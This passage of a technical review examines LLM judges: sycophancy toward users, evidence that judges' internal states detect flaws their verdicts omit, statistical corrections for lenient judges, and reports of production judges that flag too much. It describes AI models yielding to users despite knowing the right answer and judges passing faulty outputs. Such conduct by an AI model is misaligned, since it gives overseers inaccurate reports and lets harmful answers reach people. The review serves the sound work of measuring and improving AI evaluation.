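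The follow-up also made most models more willing to give up wrong answers. GPT-4.1 did so in 49.0% of cases in conversation and 39.7% side by side. Averaged over all the models, the rate of giving up wrong answers exceeded the rate of giving up right ones by 21.1 points in conversation and 24.6 side by side. A user's objection therefore seems mainly to make models more willing to change their answers, and only slightly worse at telling which answer is right. These judges had to choose one of two answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have rejected both.

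*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) distinguishes between the user as the source of a claim and the user as the audience for the reply. Its experiments attribute the same false claim to different sources and vary whether the user will see the model's reply. In grading, the evaluated answer is a source of claims, but the judge's verdict often goes to a program rather than to the answer's author, and in those cases any wish for an audience's approval should matter less.

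However, the text being graded may include a user's messages. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, define sycophancy in a judge as a preference for replies that agree with or flatter that user, regardless of accuracy. To separate this from missing knowledge, they add irrelevant features such as flattery to replies and count only the pairs that the judge first got right. A judge whose verdict then changes had identified the better reply before the feature was added. This bias could matter for medical chatbots, where the patient often states a belief and the evaluated reply confirms it.

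### False premises in law, medicine and mathematics

Specialist texts often contain authoritative-looking claims that a judge must decide whether to trust. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) compares how models handle misleading sources in law and medicine. The legal test has 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. The accompanying documents contained altered details, such as a different effective date, and the medical passages contained altered symptoms or test results. The prompt allowed the models to disregard a source that seemed misleading.

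Models, especially larger ones, relied too heavily on the false legal sources. In medicine, correct sources reliably helped models. Molfetta and colleagues attribute the contrast to the nature of law, where the right answer depends on which authority is valid and when. The contrast may also come from training data, which probably contains far more about common diseases than about which EU regulation repealed which. A model that hasn't learned the true date has little basis for rejecting a plausible false one. In that case, it accepts the source because it lacks the relevant knowledge. The error would count as suppressed criticism only if the model could state the rule correctly without the document.

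*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement with a false claim as sycophantic only when the model correctly answers a neutral version of the question.

*BrokenMath* (2025) asked the small model Qwen3-4B to prove the opposite of each theorem in a set of false theorems, and the model went along with this true version in 97.7% of cases. The paper concludes that the model follows the prompt rather than a sincere belief in the false theorem. This seems right, in that the experiment rules out a firmly held false belief. But it doesn't show that the model knew the theorem was false, because a model with no idea which version was true would behave the same way.

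### Detecting a fault and stating it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) made an early measurement of the gap between the flaws a model can detect and those it can describe. They trained OpenAI models to answer questions, to judge whether an answer had a flaw, and to describe the flaw. They compared the last two abilities by using each to choose the better of two answers. For detection, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. For criticism, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how valid and serious the critiques were, and they kept the answer with the less damaging critique. If the answers chosen by detection were better than those chosen by critique, the model could detect flaws that its critiques did not convey.

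The models were better at detecting flaws than at criticising them on summaries and logic puzzles, but better at criticism on addition problems and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same as the models grew more capable. The method slightly favours criticism because a person checks the critiques, so the model can benefit from guesses.

The positive gaps aren't evidence that models are reluctant to criticise, though they are often cited as a sign that models know more than they say. Saunders and colleagues used only supervised tuning on human examples, so preference tuning can't have caused the gap. They also required a critique of every answer, even a perfect one, so the models could not stay silent. They suggest that a model might recognise the style of a careless writer and expect a flaw without knowing what it is. Such a judge would have no specific criticism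 to hold back, even though its suspicion is useful.

Later studies train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the right verdict from the numbers that the judge computes while reading. If the probe does better than the judge, the judge's internal state contains information that its verdict doesn't use. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tried this on 50 open models, using pairs of answers in which the worse one looks better on the surface.

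| Method on the misleading pairs | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Judges' own verdicts | 45.6% |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 79.9% |
| Probe | 84.6% |
| Probe, without length and other surface features | 68.6% |
| Same probe, trained on shuffled labels | 50.7% |

Much of the probe's advantage comes from length, but some remains after controlling for it, so the judges' internal states contained information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect. The probe had almost no advantage on JudgeBench, a benchmark of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions, where it was right 54.8% of the time and the verdicts 54.5%. It also had no advantage when a judge graded single answers against a rubric, which is the usual format in medicine. For judges like these, the information needed to judge expert questions seems to be missing or hard to extract, though many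 of the 50 models are small and stronger judges may differ.

Mukherjee and Sitaram caution that a probe doesn't show whether the judge used the information. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) supports this caution. Models' internal states predicted errors that their written reasoning did not mention, but four attempts to use these signals to correct the reasoning failed.

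In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, probes trained on experts' ratings usually matched the experts better than the judges' own scores did. These probes learn how experts use the rating scale as well as what the judge has noticed, so they can outperform a judge that held back no criticism but interpreted the criteria differently.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, changed only the wording of the grading question. They measured how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. When they asked small open models whether an answer was correct, the models' verdicts reached about 0.79 and a probe reached 0.82. When they asked whether it was incorrect, the verdicts fell to 0.67, but a version of the probe designed to ignore the wording still reached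 0.80. The models had assessed the answers almost as well as before, but their verdicts reflected that assessment less accurately.

With the ordinary question, the verdicts therefore already contained nearly everything the probe could find. The judge could still be lenient, because the measure depends only on the order of the scores. A judge with a low bar for acceptance could rank every faulty answer below every sound one and still accept them all. Detecting this requires comparing the judge's threshold with its ranking. Such leniency could explain why GPT-4 left harmful advice unmentioned in the study with dietitians, but the published comparison can't show whether it did.

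### Yielding out of uncertainty

A model may also yield because it was unsure to begin with. Guo and colleagues, whose results for GPT-5.4 suggested both causes, measured uncertainty by asking each question up to 100 times and calculating the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the share of runs in which the model chose answer a. H is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly between two. The table gives the average rate at which their seven models switched to a new, wrong option.

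| Questions | All | Same answer every time | Varying answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 31.3% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 26.6% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 12.6% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 19.2% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Uncertainty clearly makes models more likely to yield. In an extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B switched its answer on 7.0% of the economics questions it answered consistently and 77.2% of those it answered inconsistently. But uncertainty explains little of the yielding in medicine. If the models had yielded on all diagnostic questions as often as they did on those they answered consistently, the overall rate would have fallen only from 31.3% to 29.0%. The yielding that uncertainty doesn't explain isn't necessarily sycophancy, because Guo and colleagues tested only tuned models and did not check whether the first answers were correct.

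Yao and colleagues avoided both problems by including versions of the models from before tuning and using only questions that the model had answered correctly. They also measured the model's confidence in each answer as the difference in log-probability between that answer and the one the user suggested. When the user's objection named an alternative, most of the tuned models abandoned high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones, which would be unlikely if uncertainty were the whole explanation. This is the strongest evidence that models sometimes yield to users despite having the knowledge to answer correctly, although it comes from conversations about multiple-choice questions.

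The nearest evidence for judges is Xu's fact-checking experiment, in which two models recognised about two thirds of the conflicts they had ignored in their verdicts. Uncertainty could explain some of those cases, since a judge that is 60% sure of one side may pick it when forced to decide and mention the conflict when asked. Repeating both the verdict and the question many times would help to distinguish uncertainty from suppressed criticism. An uncertain judge should vary from run to run in both its verdicts and its answers about the fault, whereas a judge that suppresses criticism should nearly always accept the work and nearly always identify the fault when asked.

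## How judge errors distort scores and what can be corrected

Whatever causes a judge's mistakes, their effect on a model's score depends only on how often the judge accepts faulty outputs and rejects sound ones. Most scores of this kind are pass rates, the share of a model's outputs that the judge accepts. Some of the accepted outputs are sound and some are faulty, so

pass rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × (1 − TNR)

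where the true rate is the share of outputs that are sound, TPR is the judge's true positive rate and TNR is its true negative rate.

Suppose the TPR is 96% and the TNR is 25%, roughly the rates that Jain and colleagues found for judges of programming feedback. A model with 70% sound outputs then scores 0.70 × 0.96 + 0.30 × 0.75, or 89.7%. A model with 50% sound outputs scores 85.5%. The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 4.2 points.

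When a judge has the same TPR and TNR on two models, it multiplies the true gap between their scores by TPR + TNR − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. This factor is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts faulty outputs as often as sound ones. Here it is 0.21. A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance, so showing that these two models differ would take about eleven times as many outputs with this judge as with a perfect one.

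Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that the error changes direction as models improve. A judge overrates models whose true rate of sound outputs is below (1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR) and underrates those above it. For the judge in the example, this turning point is about 95%, so it would overrate almost every model but would give one with 99% sound outputs a score of 95.8%.

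### Recovering the true rate

If both of the judge's rates are known, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

true rate = (pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the pass rate of 89.7%, it gives 0.147 / 0.21, or 70%.

The result is very sensitive to the TNR because dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the inputs. If the TNR is really 25% but a developer assumes it is 30%, the same pass rate converts to about 76%. Assuming 20% gives about 61%.

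Measuring the TNR to within five points takes about 290 expert-labelled faulty outputs. With the 70% model, experts would have to label about 960 random outputs to find that many. Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected estimate of the true rate would still be uncertain by about nine points in either direction, even if the judge graded an unlimited number of further outputs. The experts could instead count the sound outputs among their 960, which would give the true rate to within three points.

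The correction works better with a more accurate judge. Lee and colleagues calculate when the corrected estimate is more precise than one based on the expert labels alone. If the TPR and TNR are equal, both must be above about 85%, and even then the correction helps only when the true rate isn't close to 0% or 100%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

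*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how poorly the correction can perform in an expert field. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, read their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. It passed 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, although the models had chosen the right option only 33% and 31% of the time. Fiedler used labels for about 370 of Qwen's answers to estimate the judge's error rates. The corrected accuracy for Qwen was 22%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 50%. The labels alone would have given an interval of about five percentage points on either side of the estimate.

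Even a perfect correction recovers only a model's average score. If the judge in the example grades 1,000 outputs from the 70% model, it accepts 897, of which 225 are faulty. A developer who knows the judge's error rates can work out that about a quarter of the accepted outputs are faulty, but not which ones. The correction can therefore help someone compare medical chatbots, but it can't identify individual harmful answers before they reach patients.

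### Why one correction does not fit every model

Developers would need fewer expert labels if they could measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new model. Lee and colleagues assume that the rates are the same for the labelled outputs and the new ones. Jain and colleagues assume that they are the same across evaluated models, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. It is false if the judge shares errors with some models but not others.

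Suppose a judge accepts 96% of sound outputs from any model, but rejects 60% of an unrelated model's faulty outputs and only 20% of a related model's.

| | Unrelated model | Related model |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 70% | 60% |
| True negative rate | 60% | 20% |
| Pass rate | 79.2% | 89.6% |
| Corrected with the model's own TNR | 70% | 60% |
| Corrected with a shared TNR of 40% | 53% | 82% |

The worse model scores 10 points higher. The shared correction subtracts the same amount from both pass rates and divides both by the same J, so it can never change the order of two models. Here it widens the worse model's lead.

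How well a shared correction works therefore depends on why the judge is lenient. If preference tuning had made the judge equally lenient towards every model, its TNR would be low but similar across models, and one correction could work for all of them. Errors that the judge has in common with the models it grades lower its TNR most for the models that resemble it. Gaps in the judge's knowledge can also make its TNR vary, because a stronger model's faults are probably subtler and a poorly informed judge will miss more of them.

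Shared errors can even reverse a whole ranking. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024; conference version 2025) proves this for yes-or-no questions when a judge's own answers serve as the key and every evaluated model is right wherever the judge is right. Each question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong then lowers the model's score. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, one model gets those 80 and 5 more, and another gets those 80 and 10 more. The first model disagrees with the judge on 5 questions and scores 95%. The second disagrees on 10 and scores 90%, although it is the better model.

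A judge's rates vary between the models it judges, but not always as relatedness would predict. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), GPT, Grok and Gemini models judged answers that had adopted a planted false claim. The Grok judge caught 78% of these errors in GPT's answers and 86% in Gemini's. The GPT judge caught the fewest errors in its own answers, as one would expect from shared errors, but the Gemini judge caught the most in its own.

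In Fiedler's biology results, the judge reversed the comparison between two models, putting Gemma 3 well behind the other even though Gemma 3 was better.

| Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| True positive rate | 74.6% | 98.8% | |
| True negative rate | 34.8% | 39.5% | |
| Pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
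| Corrected with Qwen's rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 points |

The reversal came mainly from differences in the true positive rate. Mistral Large rejected a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. Favouritism towards models from the same family can't explain the reversal, because Gemma 4 31B, a newer model in Gemma 3's family, also accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers and ranked it below Qwen. The judges were grading the reasoning, so Gemma 3 may often have reached the right option with reasoning that was incomplete or wrong.

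Fiedler derives the error that results from borrowing another model's rates:

error = [true rate × ΔTPR − (1 − true rate) × ΔTNR] / J

where ΔTPR and ΔTNR are the model's own rates minus the borrowed ones, and J comes from the borrowed rates. For Gemma 3 in biology, this predicts an estimate 46 points too low, most of the actual error of 52 points.

Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models before sharing a correction. The difference was clear in biology. In mathematics, it was within the margin of error, but the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind Qwen by 8.9 points when the two were practically tied. A clear difference is therefore a reason not to share a correction, but a difference within the margin of error doesn't show that sharing is safe. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating every pair of judge and evaluated model against known answers. This is sounder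 but requires new labels for each model.

Uncorrected judge scores can also give the right gap between two models by luck. In law, the pass rates Mistral Large gave as judge put Gemma 3 ahead by 2.5 points, almost exactly the true gap of 2.6, although both pass rates were more than twice the models' true accuracy.

### How many expert labels a judge can save

If every new model needs its own labels, a judge is useful only if it reduces how many. The standard way to combine the two is prediction-powered inference, which avoids dividing by J:

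estimate = pass rate on unlabelled outputs + average of (expert's verdict − judge's verdict) on labelled outputs

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a model's 10,000 unlabelled outputs. On 300 labelled outputs from the same model, it accepts 91% and the experts accept 71%. The judge's acceptance rate is 20 points too high on the labelled outputs, so subtracting 20 points from 90% gives an estimated expert acceptance rate of 70%. A refined version of this correction gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they carry little information, so a useless judge does not make the estimate worse than using the expert labels alone.

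Fiedler applied the refined version to the biology questions with the same total number of labels, split between the two models. This put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Both accuracy estimates were wrong, probably because the labelled questions happened to suit Gemma 3 better.

Dorner and colleagues calculate the most that any such method can save. If experts alone would need n labels to reach a given precision, experts with a judge need at least n × (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. In terms of the rates,

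ρ² = true rate × (1 − true rate) × J² / [pass rate × (1 − pass rate)]

For the 70% model and the judge with rates of 96% and 25%, ρ² is about 0.10, so a developer who would otherwise need 1,000 labels still needs about 900, however many outputs the judge grades.

Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no better than the model it evaluates. If the judge agrees with the experts on at least half of the outputs, but no more often than the model is right, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

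Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and the judge is no more accurate, so it makes at least 10 mistakes. If those mistakes are accepting the 10 faulty answers, the judge accepts everything and its verdicts give the experts no information. The judge is most useful if it rejects all 10 faulty answers and mistakenly rejects 10 sound ones. Even then, a rejected answer is as likely to be sound as faulty. Here ρ² is 0.44, so experts need to label about 560 answers instead of 1,000. As the model's accuracy approaches 100%, the largest possible saving in labels approaches one half.

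Because of this limit, the Rogan–Gladen correction isn't worth using on a single model when the judge is no better than that model. Lee and colleagues' condition for the correction to beat the expert labels alone is equivalent to ρ² being above 0.5, which such a judge can't reach.

The theorem assumes that each verdict is either right or wrong, that experts label a random sample, and that the method is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average whatever the judge's rates are. Borrowing the rates from another model can save more labels, but the method is then no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. Choosing which outputs to label can also save labels. On a general-knowledge test, *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) matched the precision of 200 random labels with 144 chosen ones, or 28% fewer.

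If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the largest possible saving in expert time rises from a half to three quarters. This could happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, for instance when the judge has a correct reference answer. Experts need time to write the references, but the same references can be used for every later model. If a new medical model knows more than the judge and the questions have no references, the saving is still limited to a half.

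Actual savings in human labels are often far below this limit. Dorner and colleagues tested judges on multiple-choice questions and on the chatbot questions of Zheng and colleagues. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the possible saving exceeded one half only when the strongest judges assessed Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a plain verdict helped somewhat. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2's choices between chatbot answers had a correlation of only 0.18 with people's choices, which would save about 3% of the labels. The correlation may be low partly because people's preferences are themselves inconsistent.

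High agreement with experts doesn't guarantee a large saving in labels. The judge in the first example agrees with experts on 74.7% of the 70% model's outputs, so the theorem doesn't cover it, yet it saves only a tenth of the labels. Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge with 90% agreement can overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10. An agreement of 90% therefore guarantees the right order only for models more than 20 points apart.

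### Checking judges without an answer key

Some of a judge's mistakes can be detected without expert labels because its verdicts contradict each other. If one answer is better, but a judge prefers answer A when A comes first and answer B when B comes first, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the small Qwen3-1.7B reversed its verdict in 32% of pairs when the order changed, so at least 16% of its verdicts were wrong. The stronger MiniMax models reversed theirs in 12–15% of pairs. Across eight judges, those that reversed less often were also more accurate.

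Consistency alone is poor evidence of accuracy. A judge that has learned an outdated dietary rule may apply it every time, regardless of the order in which the answers appear. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of a dental-hygiene chatbot, cites a case in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

Comparing two judges gives a similar minimum number of errors. If they disagree on 30 of 100 outputs, each of which is either sound or faulty, exactly one judge is wrong about each of those 30. Together they have made at least 30 mistakes, so at least one judge is no more than 85% accurate, though the verdicts alone don't show which.

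*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into a general test. The user sets a standard, such as being right more than half the time on each type of verdict. The method then checks, for every possible answer key, whether all the judges could meet that standard. If no key allows this, at least one judge must fall short, so in principle the test never raises a false alarm.

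The worked example uses 25 comparisons of chatbot answers graded by GPT-4 and by Zheng and colleagues. GPT-4 chose the first answer 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times, while the human graders' totals were 4, 18 and 3. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that no answer key lets both graders exceed 50% on all three verdicts, but one does. If the first answer was better in 6 comparisons, the second in 14, and 5 were ties, GPT-4 could have been right on 5, 10 and 5 of them, and the human graders on 4, 14 and 3. The alarm should therefore not have gone off. Both graders did fall short of the 50% standard when compared with the majority vote of other human experts. GPT-4 recognised only 1 of the 4 comparisons in which the experts preferred the first answer. Applied correctly, the method would have missed these failures because the two graders' totals did not differ enough to prove them.

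Corrada-Emmanuel notes that one can add a proposed answer key as another grader. The test may then show that the key and the judges can't all be right, but not whether the key is wrong. Such a result would be a good reason to recheck the key, because answer keys often contain errors.

Other methods try to estimate each judge's error rates from how often the judges agree. The best known, Dawid–Skene, assumes that judges err independently once the correct answer is fixed. If all but one of the judges share a misconception, the one without it can therefore look unreliable because it often disagrees with the rest. Kohli tried this method, and also weighting judges by their accuracy, on a panel of nine judges whose votes were equivalent to about two independent votes. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

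No comparison of verdicts can detect an error that every judge makes. Finding one takes someone with outside knowledge of the subject.

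## Reports from use and trials of remedies

Companies that run judges on live products can't have a specialist read every output, so they need the judges to pick out the ones a person should review. At MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, the judges did this badly because they rejected too many outputs. Most research has found the opposite fault, leniency, but the same judge can have both faults.

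### False alarms at MagicSchool

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 judges that check MagicSchool's replies to teachers and students. Each judge looks for one kind of fault, such as a false factual claim, excessive praise or a failure to respond to a student in distress. When a judge rejects a reply, it raises a flag for an analyst to investigate. A separate moderation system, not the judges, blocks replies.

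Over six months, 2.5 million evaluations produced 140,000 flags, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of them. That alone doesn't prove those flags were false alarms, because a lenient second judge would also dismiss real faults. In another case, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a single day. The team had to investigate before it could tell that the measurement had changed rather than the replies.

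Rohlfs and colleagues made three changes. They ran most judges several times on each reply, up to five, and raised a flag only if every run rejected it. They chose a model for each fault from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. They also softened most of the rubrics so that a judge would reject a reply only for clear faults, or only for faults that dominated it. The old rubric on flattery allowed a judge to fail a reply for three phrases of praise, even if the reply also corrected the student's work. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must visibly displace the educational content.

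They tested the old and new versions on 2,482 invented cases with replies from Sonnet 4.5, and on 570 replies written to contain a severe fault. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real faults among the flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe faults caught, by judge | 73–100% | 100% |

The improvement is too large to be an artefact, though the exact figures are uncertain. Fixed rules settled many of the 4,002 early flags, while people checked all 88 later ones. The team also chose its final settings using the same cases, so precision on new cases may be lower. Softer rubrics probably account for most of the improvement, because going from one run to three cut the flags by only about 40% for three of the judges, and five of the final judges still use a single run.

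The old version used Sonnet 4.5 for every judge, so the model was grading its own replies, and it still raised thousands of false alarms. Any self-preference it had was much weaker than the effect of a strict rubric.

### How a lenient judge can raise too many alarms

A judge's precision depends heavily on how rare faults are. If one of 10,000 replies is faulty, a judge that catches it but also flags 1% of the sound replies raises about 101 flags, and only one is correct.

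A lenient judge can do even worse. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of sound outputs and rejects 25% of faulty ones, roughly the rates that Jain and colleagues found for programming feedback. Among a million replies, 100 of them faulty, it would flag 25 faulty replies and about 40,000 sound ones, so only one flag in 1,600 would be correct. With programming feedback, where about 7.5% of items were invalid, a third of the same judge's flags would be correct. An analyst at a school company could therefore be right to call this judge oversensitive, and a researcher with a test set could be right to call it lenient.

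MagicSchool's old judges may have had both problems. They raised 4,002 flags but found at least 19 fewer real faults than the new version, if the two checks of the flags are comparable. Base rates don't fully explain the contrast with other studies. The old judges caught most of the severe faults, which suggests that they were stricter than the judges of programming feedback. Their tasks were also different, with long checklists in which any one item could fail a reply.

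The 100% capture rate is weak evidence that the judges catch subtle faults. For most categories, Rohlfs and colleagues kept a severe case only if people and several language models agreed that it was faulty, so the test left out faults that those models missed. Some judges had only a dozen cases, and a judge that catches 12 of 12 could have a true capture rate as low as about 74%. Rohlfs and colleagues present the test as a check on obvious failures, and they warn that their unanimous-rejection rule would be unsuitable for moderating replies before users see them.

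The more lenient rubrics could be a serious problem in medicine or law. One of the standard changes tells the judge to pass a reply if the violation is a matter of judgement. A judge with shaky medical knowledge may be unsure whether the drug dose in a fluent answer is wrong, treat the error as a matter of judgement, and pass the answer. Even at MagicSchool, one trial version of the student-safety rubric passed a reply that answered an academic question but ignored the student's statement that everything was falling apart. The team rejected that version because a test case exposed the problem. A developer in an expert field would need specialists to write such cases.

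### Other reports and Google's advice

A judge's errors can also make a product look better than it is. DataRobot's *Judging judges* reports that the company appeared to reach breakthrough accuracy on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company finances, after switching to self-hosted open-source models. Its staff discovered the problem only when they examined how the judge was grading the answers. DataRobot warns that judges can accept confident but wrong answers, and it built a set of human-labelled answers to test judges. This is a company's account of one episode, but it shows a judge's grades misleading users in a specialist field.

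Scale AI's *Smoothing out LLM variance* reports a different problem in tests of a chatbot for students. Judge models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all gave inconsistent results when they repeated the same evaluation. Scale AI's remedy is a "cohort of judges", which can smooth out random variation.

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises the guidance on auditing judges that Google published in October 2026. Developers should first run the judge repeatedly on the same output and measure how much its scores vary. They should then compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Finally, they should split the task among judges that each apply one criterion, and compare at least two models on the same output.

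The comparison with experts matters most for specialist work, because the other two checks can't detect an error that all the judges share. Google suggests that agreement between models can help teams spot a decline in quality without immediate human review. This would work when the fault is in one judge, for example after a bad upgrade.

*Build an expert judge*, part of Google's Chrome for Developers documentation, advises teams to refine their criteria until their experts agree on which cases pass and which fail, before comparing a judge with those experts. This takes expert time, but it reduces the risk of blaming the judge for ambiguity in the criteria.

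### Which verdicts should count

MagicSchool's rule of unanimous rejection is one of several ways to combine verdicts. Learning Commons' *Core concepts*, a guide to judges for educational material, recommends running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict. A third option is to reject an output after even a few negative verdicts. Suppose each of three independent runs has a 60% chance of rejecting a faulty output and a 5% chance of rejecting a sound one.

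| Runs needed to reject an output | Faulty outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 22% | 0.01% |
| At least two | 65% | 0.7% |
| At least one | 94% | 14% |

Runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the differences between rules are smaller in practice. But the choice of rule always trades missed faults against false alarms. Rejecting only when every run does suits a company whose analysts are overwhelmed, while a hospital screening advice for patients would usually want to reject when any run does.

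Jain and colleagues tested the stricter kind of rule on their feedback for student programs. Under their "minority veto", an item counts as invalid if at least 4 of 14 judges reject it. The veto estimated each model's share of valid feedback to within 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote and 17.6 for the worst single judge. The first two figures come from cleaned data. Before cleaning, about a tenth of the verdicts were missing or unusable, and the majority vote was off by as much as 14.8 points. The veto was largely unaffected because it counts only rejections.

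The veto still makes many individual mistakes, even though the error in the overall score is small. It accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback but rejected only 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote. At those rates, among 1,000 items with 75 invalid ones, it would wrongly accept about 52 and wrongly reject about 42. These errors nearly cancel, so the estimated share of valid items is only one percentage point too high. At the same rates, a model with only half its feedback valid would score 82%.

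No voting rule could have solved the problem entirely, because all 14 judges missed the same invalid items, about a quarter of the total. The veto does help when a few judges are strict enough to reject what the others accept. Running it takes no expert labour, but Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four votes was the best threshold. They did not test it in other fields.

### The regression correction

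To correct for lenient judges more directly, Jain and colleagues estimated every judge's error rates together with every model's share of valid feedback. Each of the 14 models judged the feedback from all 14, which gave 196 pass rates. Using the same formula as the correction for a single judge, they then found the 14 shares of valid feedback and 28 judge error rates that best fit these pass rates. A high pass rate could mean good feedback or a lenient judge, so the method also penalises estimates that stray from the known values for models whose feedback people have labelled.

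Without these labels, the largest error averaged 15.8 points, about as bad as the worst single judge. With labels for one model, the method matched the best veto, and with labels for five, the error fell to 1.2 points.

Jain and colleagues describe the regression's 1.2-point error as a maximum and as a twofold improvement on the veto, but this comparison overstates the regression's advantage. Only six models had human labels, and each trial used five of them for calibration, which left one to test. The 1.2 points are therefore the average error over six such trials, while the veto's 2.8 points are its largest error on any of the six models.

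The six models also had very similar validity rates, with four between 92.8% and 93.5%. A developer who ignored the judges and guessed each model's rate from the average of the other five would be off by about 2.3 points on average. The regression roughly halves that error, so it does help, but by less than the drop from 17.6 points suggests.

Labelling the feedback from five models took an estimated 200 person-hours, or about 40 hours per model. That could be worthwhile for a developer who will compare many later models on the same task. Medical or legal labelling would probably cost much more per hour. The correction would be less accurate if the judges' error rates varied between models. Jain and colleagues leave to future work any tests in fields where experts disagree.

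### A test for replacing human raters

A developer may instead want to know whether a judge is good enough to replace a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for this, which needs at least three human raters and typically 50 to 100 items. With three experts as the raters, that is about 150 to 300 verdicts.

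The test leaves out one expert at a time and compares that expert and the judge with the remaining experts. Let ρ_f be the share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the omitted expert does, and ρ_h the share on which the omitted expert matches them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count towards both. The judge wins against that expert if the data show with enough confidence that

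ρ_h − ρ_f < ε

where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the experts, after a correction for making several comparisons.

Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts, because expert time costs more. The test is therefore most lenient where mistakes are likely to be most serious. Suppose three dietitians agree that 90 of 100 diet plans are sound and 10 are faulty, and the judge accepts all 100. The judge ties with each dietitian on 90 plans and loses on 10, so ρ_h − ρ_f is 0.1. With 100 plans, that is significantly below 0.2 (p < 0.001), so the judge passes without detecting any faults. With ε at 0.1, it would fail. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for data in which one label dominates. Anyone screening for rare faults should use that version or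 test the faulty outputs separately.

One study tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten sets of human ratings. For nine of the ten sets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Three of the sets had raters classed as experts. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini passed on one of these, which concerned emotional support for LGBTQ teenagers, and no model passed on the other two. When four rated examples were added to the prompt, two models passed on one of those two, a set of news summaries. The examples probably helped the models use the rating scale as people did, which suggests that part of their earlier failure was not due to a lack of knowledge.

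An overall pass can hide failures on the qualities that matter most. Two of the four models tested on images of skin lesions passed overall, but the models judged colour well and struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, which are warning signs of melanoma. The raters for those images were skilled but not expert. For the emotional-support replies, every model passed on sensitivity, but on four of the ten qualities no model passed.

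A pass also applies only to the kind of output tested, as the German legal study showed. A judge would do best on this test by always giving the raters' majority verdict, even where the majority is wrong.

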